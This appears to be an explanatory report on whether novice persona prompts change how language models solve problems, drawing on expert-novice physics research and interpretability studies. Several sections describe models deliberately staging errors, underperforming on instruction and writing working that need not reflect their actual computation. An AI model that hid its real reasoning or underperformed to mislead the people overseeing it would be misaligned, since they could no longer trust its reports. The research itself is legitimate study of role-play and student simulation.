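# Whether Telling a Language Model to Act Like a Novice Changes How It Solves Problems

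## What separates a novice's method from a novice's tone

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Users steer a model with a prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Many prompts tell the model who to be, such as "You are a physics student" or "Answer as a patient tutor". This kind of instruction is called a persona prompt, or role prompt. A novice prompt is a persona prompt that assigns low or partial skill, such as that of a beginner, a weak student, an undergraduate or a child.

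A trainee teacher may write a novice prompt to get a simulated pupil to practise on, and a designer of teaching software may write one to test an exercise before real pupils use it. Researchers write them too. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) told a model to act as a novice student and produce the next thing a chemistry student would say while working on a problem.

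A model told to act like a novice often sounds like one, but it is harder to tell whether it also solves problems differently. Readers can look for evidence in the intermediate steps that models commonly write before or with the answer. They can read these steps, called visible reasoning or chain of thought, much as an examiner reads the working on a student's paper.

In this section, tone means how an answer is worded (its hesitation, confidence, vocabulary and length). Method means the principle, representation (such as a sketch or a set of equations), algorithm and order of steps used to reach the answer. Accuracy is the share of final answers that are correct.

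### Three readings of "act like an undergraduate"

Someone who types "act like an undergraduate" may want the model to talk like one. The model could then solve the problem by any method, as long as the explanation is informal and a bit tentative.

The same words could also mean "know only what an undergraduate knows", in which case the model should avoid techniques from graduate courses but otherwise do as well as it can. Or the user may want the model to solve problems the way an undergraduate would, noticing what a student would notice, taking steps in the same order, and getting stuck in the same places.

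If a model solves a problem the same way with and without the novice prompt, that counts as a failure only if there is some reason to think that a person in the role would have worked differently. A good undergraduate may well solve a problem from a first-year textbook by the textbook method, and so may a professor. A model that uses this method in both cases is still working as a good undergraduate might. Judging whether the prompt failed therefore requires knowing how real novices work, which psychologists began to study closely in the late 1970s, often with physics students.

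### What novices and experts see in a problem

The best-known experiment, reported in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981), compared eight advanced physics doctoral students, the experts, with eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics, the novices. Each person sorted 24 textbook problems on cards into groups by how similar their solutions would be. They had no pencil and paper, so they couldn't work the problems out first.

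Experts and novices made about the same number of groups (8.4 and 8.6 on average), but they grouped the problems differently. All eight novices put together two problems about rotating discs, and seven paired two problems about blocks on inclined planes. The experts paired problems that had no obvious objects in common. Six of the eight experts matched two problems because the law of conservation of energy solves both, and six matched another two that call for Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration). When the researchers asked for reasons, novices mostly named objects and other surface features, while experts named laws.

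The experts were also slower on the first sort, taking 45 seconds per problem compared with the novices' 30, so slow, laborious work is not necessarily a sign of a beginner. Chi and colleagues suggest that the experts had to process each problem more deeply to find its underlying principle.

Sorting problems is different from solving them, so the same researchers ran some smaller studies that come closer to method. In one, two experts and two novices had three minutes to say everything they could about a type of problem and how to solve it. On inclined planes, an expert's remarks amounted to rules with a condition and an action: if the plane is smooth, use conservation of mechanical energy; if it is not, use the work done by friction. The novices mostly mentioned quantities to find, such as the angle of the slope, the mass of the block and the coefficient of friction, though one added that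 trigonometry will give the acceleration on a frictionless surface.

In another of these studies, two physicists and two students with an A in mechanics described their "basic approach" to a series of problems. One problem has a block falling from a height onto a spring and asks for the spring's maximum compression. An expert equated the potential energy at the top with the energy stored in the spring at the bottom. A novice took the formulas for the force of gravity, *F = Mg*, and the force of a spring, *F = −kx*, noticed that both contain *F*, and set them equal. This finds the point where the two forces balance, but the block is still moving there, so the spring compresses further. The two attempts differ in method because no rewording would turn the novice's into the expert's.

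These follow-up studies compared two experts with two novices, so they illustrate the difference but cannot measure how common it is. Even the 1981 sorting experiment had only eight of each. In *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, Wolf (2012) credits that experiment with firmly establishing the view that novices sort by surface features and experts by deep structure, and with prompting a great many further studies. In one of these, *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh gave a sorting task that included some of the original problems to three introductory classes, and reported findings that contrast with the 1981 results. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, they report that each class had more than a hundred students and treat expertise as varying within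 a class, which a sample of eight could hardly reveal.

The original paper also shows a hint of this spread. Chi and colleagues asked a fourth-year physics major to sort a new set of problems. He sorted by principle but subdivided by object, putting force problems with springs in one group and force problems on inclined planes in another. He was also an undergraduate, so a prompt that specifies only "undergraduate" leaves open whether the model should resemble him or someone with one semester of mechanics.

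### Which end of the problem they start from

Novices and experts can also differ in the order of their steps. Chi, Glaser and Rees (1981), in *Expertise in Problem Solving*, a review of the research up to that time, explain the difference with a small abstract example. Suppose a solver has two equations:

- *e = f(a, b)*
- *d = f(c, e)*

The problem gives *a*, *b* and *c*, and the solver must find *d*. A solver who works forward starts with the known values, using *a* and *b* to find *e*, then *c* and *e* to find *d*. A solver who works backward starts with the equation for *d*, notices that *e* is missing, uses the other equation to find it, and substitutes the result. Both use the same two equations and reach the same answer.

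The early evidence that experts work forward and novices backward came from *Individual differences in solving physics problems* (Simon and Simon, 1978), which recorded one expert and one novice thinking aloud as they solved simple problems about motion. According to the review, the expert was about four times as fast. The novice made about five remarks per problem on the work itself, such as noticing a mistake, announcing a plan or judging progress, while the expert made about one. So a novice prompt that produces more "wait, let me check that" copies a real feature of how novices talk, but that feature is mostly tone.

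Simon and Simon also wrote two small computer programs that reproduced the order in which their two subjects chose equations. The programs contained basically the same equations, and the only difference that mattered was how each one picked the next equation. Two solvers can therefore know the same formulas and still approach a problem differently, so "know only what an undergraduate knows" and "solve like an undergraduate" are separate requests.

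*Expert and Novice Performance in Solving Physics Problems* (Larkin, McDermott and colleagues, 1980) presented the contrast as a general one. Hambrick (1998), who summarised the article, illustrates the contrast with the problem of finding how fast a block is moving when it reaches the bottom of a rough slope. The expert uses the given quantities to compute the acceleration, and then the speed. The novice first writes down an equation that contains the speed, then tries to find the other quantities it needs.

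*Models of competence in solving physics problems* (1980), a companion article by the same researchers, describes two fuller programs, one for more competent solvers and one for less competent ones. The novice program selects an equation because it contains the wanted quantity, matches the symbols to the problem, and then uses the equation. The expert program selects an equation because the known quantities are enough to solve it, and records the new value in a single step. The programs accounted well for the order in which people applied principles to problems about motion and forces.

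Larkin's later work suggests how working backward could develop into working forward. The review describes a program that starts by working backward and, whenever it finds a value, stores a direct rule for finding that value again. After enough problems, it no longer needs the backward search and works forward. On this account, working forward results from practice with a particular kind of problem, so experts should stop doing it when the problems get hard enough. The review notes that experts do go back to planning from the goal on harder problems.

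Beginners do not always work backward. In *How Novices Solve Physics Problems*, Scanlon and O'Shea (1982) recorded the speech and handwriting of seven adult students who had spent three weeks on elementary mechanics, and saw no backward working. Most of the students started by writing down the equations they knew, and the weaker ones had fixed routines for coping, such as always drawing a diagram. Scanlon and O'Shea came to think that some students were only pretending to look for a solution, with remarks like "well suppose I try", in the hope of getting any answer and being done with it. In computer programming, Trafton and Reiser report that beginners in LISP tend to reason forward from the input data, and that making them work backward gave them more trouble.

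Whether novices work backward depends on the field, the difficulty of the problem and how inexperienced they are. Novices also differ among themselves, as Zajchowski and Martin (1993) observed in *Differences in the Problem Solving of Stronger and Weaker Novices in Physics*, a study of ten university students solving problems on Newton's second law. But the review by Chi and colleagues notes that even when novices get the right answer, they tend to approach the problem quite differently from experts. This observation does not depend on the direction in which novices work, and it matters a good deal for judging a language model.

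### One block, two routes

A block starts from rest and slides down a frictionless slope 2 metres long, at 30 degrees to the horizontal. Gravity accelerates falling objects at 9.8 m/s². How fast is the block moving at the bottom?

One route goes through forces. Only the part of gravity that points along the slope speeds the block up, and that part gives an acceleration of

*a = g sin 30° = 9.8 × 0.5 = 4.9 m/s²*.

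For an object that starts from rest and accelerates steadily over a distance *s*, the final speed obeys *v² = 2as*, so

*v² = 2(4.9)(2) = 19.6*, and *v* ≈ 4.43 m/s.

The other route goes through energy. A slope of 2 metres at 30 degrees drops by *h = 2 × sin 30° = 1 m*. Without friction, all the potential energy that the block loses becomes energy of motion, so *mgh = ½mv²*. The mass cancels, which leaves

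*v² = 2gh = 2(9.8)(1) = 19.6*, and again *v* ≈ 4.43 m/s.

The two routes give the same answer because both compute 2 × 9.8 × sin 30° × 2. The forces route combines the sine with gravity to get an acceleration, and the energy route combines it with the length to get a height. On this problem, a reader therefore cannot tell from the final number which route a solver took.

Here are five invented answers. Four give each route in a confident and a hesitant tone, and the other contains a mistake that real beginners make.

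| Route | Tone | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forces | Confident | The acceleration along the slope is g sin 30° = 4.9 m/s². So v² = 2(4.9)(2) = 19.6 and v = 4.43 m/s. |
| Forces | Hesitant | Um, I think only part of gravity pulls it down the slope? Half, so 4.9. Then there's that v² = 2as formula... I get 19.6, so maybe 4.43 m/s? |
| Energy | Confident | The block drops 1 m without friction, so mgh = ½mv². Then v² = 2(9.8)(1) = 19.6 and v = 4.43 m/s. |
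| Energy | Hesitant | Not sure if this is allowed, but there's no friction, so doesn't all the height energy turn into speed? It drops 1 m, I guess, so v² is 19.6 and v is like 4.43 m/s? |
| Forces, with average speed mistaken for final speed | Confident | The acceleration is 4.9 m/s², so the slide takes 0.90 s. Speed is distance over time, so v = 2 ÷ 0.90 = 2.2 m/s. |

The hesitant answer, which uses energy, relies on the rule that one expert in the card-sorting paper gave for smooth planes, and it mentions the condition that makes the rule apply. A reader who goes by tone will still take it for a beginner's. The confident answer, which uses forces, is closer to the novice's remark about trigonometry.

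Accuracy is no better as a guide to method. The four correct answers use two different methods. The wrong answer starts with the same acceleration as the correct answers that use forces, and its only mistake is to divide the distance by the time at the end. That gives the average speed, which for a steady acceleration from rest is half the final speed. Scanlon and O'Shea recorded students mixing up these two speeds. A solver using the energy method can also make mistakes, such as using the slope's length, 2 metres, instead of its height, which gives 6.26 m/s. A model that starts to miss such problems under a novice prompt may have changed its method, kept the same method and slipped, or made the mistake on purpose.

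The written working shows which route a solver put on the page, but it may not show the solver's level. Physics courses teach both routes, and the expert who recommended energy for a smooth plane also listed force equals mass times acceleration among the things to use. Changing the problem reveals more about the solver's level. If the slope is bent into a curve with the same 1-metre drop, the energy route still gives 4.43 m/s in one line, but *v² = 2as* no longer applies because the acceleration is no longer constant. A solver who chose a route by its principle will notice this, while one who has learned to use *g sin θ* for slopes may apply the equation anyway.

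A novice prompt could therefore change four things, and each needs its own test. A reader can notice a change in tone from a single answer, but measuring a change in accuracy requires scoring many problems. Detecting a change in method requires comparing the steps, preferably on problems that novices and experts solve differently. The fourth possible change is in the beliefs that govern later steps, which a follow-up question can test. Suppose the model, playing a student, writes that the block reaches the bottom at 2.2 m/s, and the next question asks for the kinetic energy of a 1-kilogram block at that point. A student who really mistakes average speed for final speed will use 2.2 m/s and get about 2.4 joules. If the model gives the correct answer, 9.8 joules, the mistaken belief affected its earlier statement but not its later calculation.

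## How a role instruction acts on a language model

A novice prompt adds a sentence to the text the model is continuing. It does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers, fixed during training, that determine how the model continues a text. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. "You are a first-year student" can therefore affect the output only by shifting these probabilities. Because the sentence stays in the text throughout, it can shift them at any point, including when the model generates a filler word such as "um" or its first equation.

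### Method and wording as two factors

Write *q* for the question, *r* for the role and *y* for the whole answer, including any working. The model produces *y* with probability *p(y | q, r)*, the probability of that answer given the question and the role. Now sort all possible answers by method, *m*, so that each answer belongs to exactly one: forces, energy or some other route. Then

*p(y | q, r) = Σₘ p(m | q, r) · p(y | m, q, r)*

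The first factor is the chance that the answer uses method *m*. The second is the chance of this particular answer, including its wording and mistakes, given that method. Multiplying the two factors for each method and adding the results gives the total probability of the answer.

This is a rule of probability that holds for any model, so it shows where a role can act but not what the role does. If a novice prompt changes only the tone, then *p(m | q, r) = p(m | q)* for every method *m*. The model uses each method as often as it did without the role, and the role affects only the second factor.

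As an invented example, suppose a model is given the frictionless slope problem 100 times without a role, and 80 of its answers use conservation of energy. With a novice prompt, 78 out of 100 do. Chance easily produces gaps of five or six points between two sets of 100 runs, so this difference is not evidence that the method has changed, even if the answers sound hesitant. If only 30 of the novice answers used conservation of energy, chance would not plausibly explain the gap, and the role would have changed how the model approaches the problem, at least in its written answers.

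Overall accuracy might barely show this change. Suppose the model gets 95% of its energy answers and 90% of its forces answers right with either prompt. If 80 out of 100 answers use energy, overall accuracy is 94%. If only 30 do, it is 91.5%. Accuracy can also fall sharply when the method hardly changes. If the prompt that left 78 answers using energy also made the model make errors in 40% of answers with either method, accuracy would drop to 60%.

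The model's usual method may already be the one a novice would use, and the same problem arises with fictional characters. *ANIMASK* (2026) placed models in simulated stories and compared each choice a character made with what the model would do without the persona. For three-quarters of the choices, the model's default action was already one the persona would accept. In those cases, an observer cannot tell from an unchanged choice whether the model followed the role or ignored it.

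### Two pressures from training

In pretraining, the first of two main training stages, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, which includes textbooks but also confused forum posts and homework with mistakes in it. A post that starts by mixing up speed and acceleration usually doesn't go on to give a flawless solution, so the model learns to continue weak work with more weak work.

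In post-training, developers turn this predictor into an assistant, using examples of good answers and rewards for helpful and correct ones. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) observes that research on reasoning has also concentrated on making models' outputs more correct, although simulating student errors would be useful too. After this training, a model has had a lot of practice at getting problems right, and probably little at getting them wrong in the way a particular student would.

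Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many different characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a novice prompt asks the model to simulate a different character that it has already learned. Anthropic, which published the essay, is confident that this account explains an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that it explains all of their behavior or will still fit models with longer and more intensive post-training. If the account fits those models less well, novice prompts may have less effect on the models that developers have trained most intensively to reason correctly.

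Recent evidence suggests that models have a strong tendency to answer correctly, even in a novice's role. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues, 2026) tested three small reasoning models (models trained to write a long working-out before they answer) on 1,568 multiple-choice exam questions, in roles from kindergartener to university teacher. Without a role, the models got between 86% and 92% right. Simply naming a role hardly changed this, and the kindergartener did about as well as the teacher. A language model used as a judge still gave the voices between 1.2 and 1.5 points out of 2 for suiting their roles. The accuracy scores count right answers, so they don't show whether the role changed how the models reached them.

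Developers train a language model to be broadly capable, and users then ask it to behave like a learner with partial knowledge. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this tension the competence paradox in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*. They argue that models "cannot genuinely 'unknow'" what they have learned, so expert knowledge still shapes their reasoning in a novice role. The resulting mistakes can look like small departures from an expert's solution, whereas a real learner's would come from a stable misconception (a wrong rule that produces predictable errors).

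Yuan and colleagues base this claim on how models are trained and did not test it with an experiment. They are certainly right that a prompt cannot delete knowledge, because it does not alter the weights. It is less clear that the knowledge must affect every solution. Simon and Simon's two programs had basically the same equations but used them differently. A language model could likewise have the law of conservation of energy in its weights and still write a solution that does not use it. How often this happens under a novice prompt would have to be measured.

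The same paper gives three requirements for a valid simulated student, a model prompted or trained to respond as a learner would. It should apply a given misconception every time it is relevant. Its mistakes should follow from the stated limits of its knowledge, and stay the same across problems with the same structure and over a long conversation. Where those limits don't apply, it should perform at its assumed level, without expert shortcuts or random errors. To make this possible, Yuan and colleagues want designers to specify what the simulated student knows, which the instruction "act like an undergraduate" does not do on its own.

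### Three accounts of a novice's answer

Three main accounts could explain why an answer sounds like a novice's. In the restyling account, the model solves the problem as usual and words the result like a novice. In the staged-error account, it uses its full knowledge and adds mistakes to sound like a novice. In the changed-method account, the role makes the model work through the problem as a novice would.

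Each account makes different predictions about accuracy, about the errors, and about what happens when a teacher corrects the answer.

| Account | Accuracy | Kinds of error | Response to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restyling | About the same as without the role | The model's ordinary slips, in hesitant wording | There is little to correct, and follow-up answers use the right values |
| Staged error | Falls, by an amount that depends on how many mistakes the prompt seems to call for | A wrong step in an otherwise expert solution, which may differ from one version of a problem to the next | The right answer comes back at once, after almost any hint |
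| Changed method | Falls where the novice's method fails and holds up where it works | Errors that follow from the method and recur on problems with the same structure | The answer improves only if the correction deals with the faulty idea |

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) makes the last of these predictions a requirement for simulated students, which it calls selective updating. A simulated student with a misconception should move to the correct answer only when the feedback addresses that misconception. Otherwise, it should keep its belief or push back.

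The falling block from the experiments of Chi and colleagues shows how the predictions come apart. A 1-kilogram block drops from rest onto a spring whose top is 0.4 metres below it. The spring has a stiffness of 98 newtons per metre, and the question is how far it compresses. The block falls 0.4 metres plus the compression *x*, and the spring takes up all the energy, so

*9.8 × (0.4 + x) = ½ × 98 × x²*, which gives *x* = 0.4 m.

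The novice in the study set the two forces equal, which here means *9.8 = 98x*, so *x* = 0.1 m. If the block is raised to 0.75 m above the spring, the energy equation gives *x* = 0.5 m, but the novice's method still gives 0.1 m because it does not include the height.

A model that only changes its style will answer 0.4 and 0.5 metres, even if it sounds nervous. A model that works like the novice will answer 0.1 metres both times. If it is then told "check your arithmetic", it will find nothing wrong and stay at 0.1. A model that stages errors could make almost any mistake. For example, it might leave *x* out of the falling distance in the first problem, which gives 0.28 metres, and get a square root wrong in the second. After the same vague hint, it would probably give the correct answers.

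The model could also fake the novice's mistake, since balancing the forces is a familiar error. If it did this on both problems and through every follow-up question, its answers would match those of a model whose method had changed. The difference might not matter to a trainee teacher practising on the model, but researchers would have to look inside it to find out which account was true. More than one account can also apply to the same model, which may restyle its answer to an easy problem and fake an error on a harder one.

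### Following one word through the network

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the information at each token separately. The numbers that pass between these parts are called activations, and researchers can record and change them while the model runs.

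Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, used this method to trace the effect of a single persona word. They told a model "You are a good student", "You are a bad student" and so on, using 16 words in all, including words for race and colour. The model then answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They did most of the work on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, and ran checks on two other models of up to 3 billion weights.

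Activation patching takes three runs. Suppose the model answers a question correctly as a good student and wrongly as a bad one. The researchers first run the "good" prompt and save the activations, then run the "bad" prompt. In the third run, they use the "bad" prompt again but replace the output of one component, such as the attention heads of layer 9, with the output saved from the "good" run. If the score for the correct letter, relative to the average for all four letters, is higher than in the second run, that component carries some of the difference between the two personas. Repeating this for each component shows where the persona word has its effect.

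In the small Llama model, two areas stood out: the feed-forward parts of layers 1 to 3 and the attention heads of layers 9 to 11. In the first layer, replacing the activations at the persona word alone worked nearly as well as replacing them everywhere, but from the second layer on, replacing them only there soon had very little effect. The early layers affected the answer only through later layers. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early layers turn "good" or "bad" into a richer description of the persona, which the attention heads in the middle of the network then use.

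They also patched attention heads one at a time and found eight that strongly pushed the model towards the correct answer and four that pushed it away. Several of these heads put extra attention on words for race. One head in layer 15 gave more weight to words of praise and blame such as "bright" and "dull".

The word therefore changes more than the model's vocabulary, since these answers consist of one letter, but its effect on accuracy is small. On 517 questions, only one of the "good" and "bad" students was right, the good student on 272 and the bad student on 245. Both got just over half of all the questions right, and their scores differed by about 0.2 percentage points. "Dumb" and "bad" describe much the same student, yet there were 492 questions that only one of those two got right, almost as many as for "good" and "bad". Many of the changed answers may thus reflect a small model's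 sensitivity to any change in the prompt and have little to do with skill.

The experiment also doesn't show how the model solved the problems. The prompt ended with "The best answer is", so the model had to give a letter immediately, without writing out any working in which it could choose a principle or draw a diagram. Patching shows where in the model a persona word affects the answer, but a changed letter could come from a different line of reasoning, a different guess, or an association between "bad student" and wrong answers.

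### Heads that carry style

If role instructions usually just restyle answers, the network should have some way to change an answer's style without changing its content. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found components that come close to doing this. They had models answer the same questions with a prompt that called for a trait and with one that suppressed it, then subtracted the average activations under the suppressing prompt from those under the other. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that researchers can add to the activations to strengthen the trait or subtract to weaken it, which is called steering.

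The six traits were evil, sycophancy, hallucination (making things up), humour, passion and being a "loser", which the researchers describe as chronic helplessness. In each of their two main models, the same three attention heads contributed most to all six traits. Qwen2.5-7B has all three of its heads in layer 20, while Llama-3.1-8B has its three in layer 14. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads.

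To test what such heads do, the researchers gave the Qwen model prompts that called for the traits and switched off the highest-scoring heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 by setting their output to zero. The traits became much weaker, but the model's text stayed coherent and its MMLU score held steady. Switching off randomly chosen heads did not weaken the traits in this way.

This makes restyling a plausible mechanism, because the model could lose its persona and keep its knowledge. But the MMLU score is weaker evidence than it looks. In other experiments with the same models, the researchers steered so strongly that the text became incoherent, yet for five of the six traits MMLU changed by no more than half a percentage point. The score could easily stay the same, then, even if the model changed how it solved problems. None of the six traits was being a novice, either. Izawa and colleagues suggest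 that other heads may control something like reasoning style, but they did not look for them. In two larger models, heads of this kind were found in several layers, so the finding of three heads in one layer may not generalize.

### The direction of the default assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the same kind of direction on a larger scale. They asked three models, with 27 to 70 billion weights each, to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. They also recorded activations while the models answered as themselves. Then they looked for the main ways the activations differed between roles.

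The largest difference between roles was nearly the same in all three models. It ran from fantastical or unworldly characters, such as the bard and the ghost, to roles like evaluator, reviewer and consultant. The models' default character was almost at the consultant end of this scale, but somewhere in the middle of the other leading scales. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to this default character.

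Steering along the axis changed how fully a model took on a role. When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that it was a language model developed in China. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it said that it was born in São Paulo. The axis originates partly in pretraining. When the researchers steered models that had only been pretrained, moving towards the Assistant end produced more text in the voice of therapists, consultants and other helpful people. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that post-training refines a character the model could already play.

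A novice seems to differ from the Assistant in more than one way. In two of the models, "fool" was among the roles least like the Assistant. "Amateur" stood out on the second-largest scale in all three models. In Gemma 2 27B, it was at the informal end with the chef and the bartender, opposite the theorist and the perfectionist. In the other two models, it was with the teenager and the procrastinator, opposite the swarm and the hive. None of the three largest scales looked like a scale of skill.

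Lu and colleagues also followed models through long conversations in which the models had no assigned role. Emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved the models away from the Assistant, while coding, technical questions and other well-defined tasks kept them close to it. A physics problem is a well-defined task, so it may move a model back towards the Assistant while the novice prompt moves it away, although the study did not test that combination.

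They measured roles with questions designed to bring out character, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, and did not measure how the models solved problems. The axis can show how far a model has moved from its default character, but a model that has moved a long way may still solve an equation exactly the same way.

### What a model in a role represents as true

A misconception is partly a false belief, so it would help to know whether a model playing a role represents its false statements as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true or false. Then they prompted Llama 3.3 70B to be a historical figure like Darwin, and gave it statements that the person would have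 believed but that are now known to be false, such as that light waves travel through an aether.

When asked who it was, the model always answered as the character, and a model judge scored its answers to broader questions at an average of 59 out of 100 for being in character. However, the probe still placed the character's old beliefs close to other falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. The persona slightly favoured the character's own beliefs, but nowhere near enough to place them among the true statements. Further training on 300 answers in character moved the old beliefs up by only 0.05 on a scale from 0 for the average false statement to 1 for the average true one.

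Sturgeon and colleagues caution that such a probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds. Their result still counts against the idea that a prompt installs a false belief, and a novice prompt is a less detailed description than the ones they used. The result is consistent with both restyling and staged errors. It is less informative about the parts of a problem-solving method that are not beliefs. The habit of choosing an equation because it contains the unknown quantity, for example, is neither true nor false, so a truth probe cannot detect it.

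### Written steps and the computation behind them

Most people who use a novice prompt cannot see the model's activations, so they must judge the model by the steps it writes out. Those steps can differ from the computation that produced the answer, because every token comes from a full pass through the layers, and much of what happens there may not appear in the text. The models that Poonia and Jain studied wrote out no steps, yet a persona word still changed some of their answers. Sarapat and colleagues, citing 2023 research by Turpin and others, point out that a visible rationale need not reveal the process that determined the answer. They therefore make no claim about the reasoning behind their proposed technique for keeping models within a role.

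Novice prompts make this problem worse. A model told to answer like a struggling student can comply by writing text that looks like a struggling student's work, whatever it has computed. *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* (2026) gives an example in which a model playing a bewildered novice found the right equation early and then kept doubting it at great length.

A model's visible reasoning can give good evidence that it staged an error, but only weak evidence that it changed its method. If a correct expert solution appears in the working before the novice's mistake, the model clearly had that solution available when it wrote the mistake. But if no such solution appears, the model may still have computed the right answer without writing it down.

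In *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of evidence in a related task. They asked two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, to write three wrong options for each of 429 school mathematics questions. Good wrong options match the mistakes students make, so the researchers compared the models' options with those written by experts.

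Writing out its reasoning first helped DeepSeek-V3.2 produce the wrong options it was asked for. When it had to list them immediately, its lists included 34% of the experts' wrong options, and it accidentally gave the correct answer about 0.4 times per question. When it reasoned first, the match rose to 52% and it almost never gave the correct answer.

To see how the models reached their options, the researchers sorted the steps in 240 pieces of working into eight types, such as stating the correct answer, describing an error and carrying out that error. Another language model did most of the sorting, and people checked a sample. In 92.5% of DeepSeek's cases and 97.8% of GLM's, the model wrote a full correct solution before it proposed any wrong option. In about three-quarters of those cases, it then returned to a particular step and introduced an error.

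In one example, the model had to simplify *(6 + 9m)/3*. It first found the correct answer, *2 + 3m*. It then worked through three possible student mistakes: dividing only the 6 by 3, which gives *2 + 9m*; dividing only the *9m*, which gives *6 + 3m*; and adding 6 and *9m* to get *15m*, which leads to *5m*. These mistakes are believable enough that a reader who saw only the last line of each could think a real student wrote it.

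This is the procedure that the staged-error account describes, but the task encourages it. Anyone who writes wrong options needs to know the right answer to avoid it, whereas a model playing a student does not. The research on test design that Zengaffinen and colleagues review also recommends working from the correct solution, and telling the models the correct answer slightly improved their options.

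*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) comes closer to role-play. It told models to act as a confident seventh-grader who makes one plausible mistake, and gave them the wrong answer they had to reach. In a problem about a package of plastic spoons, the right answer was 10 and the student's answer was 4. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the correct result, then added a step to force the answer to 4. The model had been given a role and the error was plainly staged, but this is a single example, and the prompt had specified the wrong answer in advance.

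Models can also carry out a faulty procedure when someone describes it to them. Zengaffinen and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a description of a particular error for each of the 429 questions and told it to answer as a student who makes that error. In 92% of cases, the model gave an answer that the error could produce. A bare novice prompt describes no error, so the model has to come up with a faulty procedure itself or answer without one.

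## Whether playing a weak student lowers accuracy in mathematics

One way to test whether playing a novice makes a model err like one is to give it problems it can already solve and count how many it gets wrong in the role. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, called REVERSO. The researchers picked 100 random questions from GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, and gave each question to seven models three times.

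The researchers first told the model, in one sentence, that it was simulating a student with above-average or below-average performance in maths. This made no difference to the output. They then wrote much longer descriptions. The weak student is in middle school, makes careless errors in arithmetic, misreads questions, lacks confidence, counts on fingers and gets anxious or frustrated. They told the model to make realistic mistakes that fit this description and to label each sign of weakness in curly brackets as it went. One example was "3 + 4 = 8", labelled as a miscalculation. The strong student has the opposite traits and makes no mistakes.

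Senthil Kumar and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can follow an instruction to do worse than it normally would. They were not trying to reproduce how real pupils solve problems. The table gives the weak student's percentage of correct final answers, averaged over the three runs. The fourth column shows the results when the researchers added a sample answer by a weak student to the prompt. The last column shows the results when they had the model judge whether its first answer suited the weak student and then revise it.

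| Model | No role | Weak student | With a sample answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 62.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 27.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.3 | 88.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7 | 75.0 | 68.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 90.7 |
| o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

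Only GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and o1 lost less than 5% of their accuracy when given only the description, while the other four models lost between 12 and 29 points. These results don't support the statement in the paper's introduction that most models lost less than 5%. Among these 2024 versions, a long enough description could make some leading models fail at grade-school arithmetic, but it had no effect on o1, the only reasoning model in the group.

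The size of the drop also depended on things that have little to do with a student's ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 74% to 27% when it had to consider whether its answer suited a weak student, but rose to 93% when it was given a sample answer with a mistake in it. When the researchers also gave the student a racial background, Claude's score rose to between 88% and 90%, whichever of three backgrounds they used. In those prompts, moving the description from before the question to after it raised GPT-4o's score by 2 to 10 points.

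### What the contrast score measures

Senthil Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the weak and strong students' answers to the same question to see whether the reasoning changed even when the final answers stayed right. GPT-4o gave each pair a Degree of Contrast score from 1 to 3. A score of 1 means the two answers follow nearly identical steps and the weak student shows no difficulty. A 2 is for hesitation, small doubts and double-checking. A 3 requires repeated mistakes or substantial rethinking in the weak answer and a flawless strong answer.

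On this scale o1 averaged 2.7 and GPT-4o averaged 2.5, although o1 was right 99% of the time when playing the weak student and GPT-4o only 79%. The researchers interpret o1's score as a sign of noticeably different reasoning behaviour. The score does show that o1's two students sounded different, but the scoring guide counts mannerisms as well as logic, and the prompts had listed the mannerisms to show, so a model can earn a 2 by adding a few doubts to its usual solution.

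Another experiment in the paper shows how much the contrast score depends on wording. The model first answered as a weak or strong student, then rewrote its answer in a style that suited a student of a particular racial background. After the rewrite, o1's accuracy as a weak student was still 98% or 99%, but its contrast score had fallen from 2.7 to 2.2 or 2.3.

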